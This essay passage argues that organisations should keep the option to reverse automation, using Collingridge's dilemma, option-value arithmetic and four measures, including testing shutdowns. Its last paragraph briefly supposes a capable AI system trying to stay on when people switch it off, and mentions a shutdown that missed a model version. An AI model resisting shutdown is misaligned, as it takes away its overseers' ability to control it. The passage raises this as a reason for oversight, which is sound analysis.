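David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The retailer with the refund software could have switched it off in the first week for almost nothing, but didn't know then which refunds it would get wrong. A year later the retailer had a list of the mistakes, but no longer had clerks to handle refunds in the software's place.

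Collingridge advised people to choose options that would be quick and cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to put a value on keeping a choice open. They considered whether to develop a natural area when development can be postponed but not undone. People who expect to learn more about what the area is worth should be more reluctant to develop it now, even if they don't mind taking risks.

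A public agency faces a similar choice when it considers abolishing its manual process. Suppose its new software seems to work but has a 25% chance of developing a serious fault within two years. Keeping the manual team costs £3 million for those two years and another £3 million for the two years after that. If the software fails while the team is still there, switching back causes £1 million of disruption. If the team has gone, rebuilding it and compensating the public costs £20 million.

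| What the agency does | Cost if the software works (75%) | Cost if it fails (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishes the team now | £0 | £20 million | £5 million |
| Keeps the team for four years | £6 million | £7 million | £6.25 million |
| Keeps the team for two years, then decides | £3 million | £7 million | £4 million |

Keeping the team for two years and then deciding costs £4 million, less than abolishing it now (£5 million) or keeping it whatever happens (£6.25 million). An official who considers only the last two options will abolish the team. Being able to use what the agency learns is worth £2.25 million, the difference between keeping the team whatever happens and deciding after two years.

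In three cases out of four, the agency still ends up closing its manual process. So the argument for keeping the process for a while would apply even if everyone expected AI to run the whole agency within 20 years.

The option isn't always worth keeping. If the chance of a serious fault were below about 19%, the agency would do better to close the team now. The option is also worthless if the agency learns nothing in the two years, or learns something and ignores it, as Australian officials did when tribunals ruled against Robodebt. Waiting can also close off options. If a hospital spends two years evaluating a diagnostic AI, a patient the AI could have diagnosed may die before the evaluation ends.

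### Four ways to keep the option, and their costs

An agency can start by *limiting the software's authority*. A benefits office could let it approve claims but not refuse them. Most honest claimants would get their money quickly, and a person would decide the cases where a mistake could leave someone without food. The office would lose some money to wrongly approved claims and need staff for the refusals. A £50 limit has a similar effect for the retailer. If three in ten of its 4,000 daily requests exceed that limit, people have to decide 1,200 a day. That takes eight clerks, who cost £240,000 a year at £30,000 each, compared with £750,000 for the original 25.

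The limit also helps to *keep staff skilled*, because those eight clerks make real decisions every day. An office that automates everything has to pay people to practise. Employing five clerks just to run the refund office by hand one day a month would cost the retailer £150,000 a year, though it could give them other work in between. Managers will be tempted to cut such a team in the first bad year, since it seems to produce nothing. A minister could protect an agency's team by requiring the agency to publish how many cases it could handle without the software.

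*Expiry dates* require someone to review the evidence. The software's authority would end after, say, two years unless the agency showed how often it made mistakes, how many planted errors the reviewers caught and how long a return to manual work would take. Each review uses staff time, and suppliers may charge more for a contract that could end early. Renewal can also become a formality. In 2001, Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. If the staff trained to do the work manually have left, the agency has to renew the software's authority whatever the evidence shows.

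The remaining measure is to *test the shutdown* by switching the software off. If the retailer did this for one day every three months, its five clerks would clear 800 requests and the other 3,200 customers would wait a little longer. A hospital would have to be more careful and might test one ward at a time, with pharmacists ready to order the drugs. The first test will probably go badly, because nobody remembers a password or some other system turns out to need the software, but it is much better to discover such problems on a quiet day than during an emergency.

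The test should also check that everything has stopped, since OpenAI's shutdown in July at first missed one version of its research model. Even if refund software passed every test, that wouldn't show that people could switch off a far more capable system that was trying to stay on. It is safest to limit such a system's authority before giving it any.
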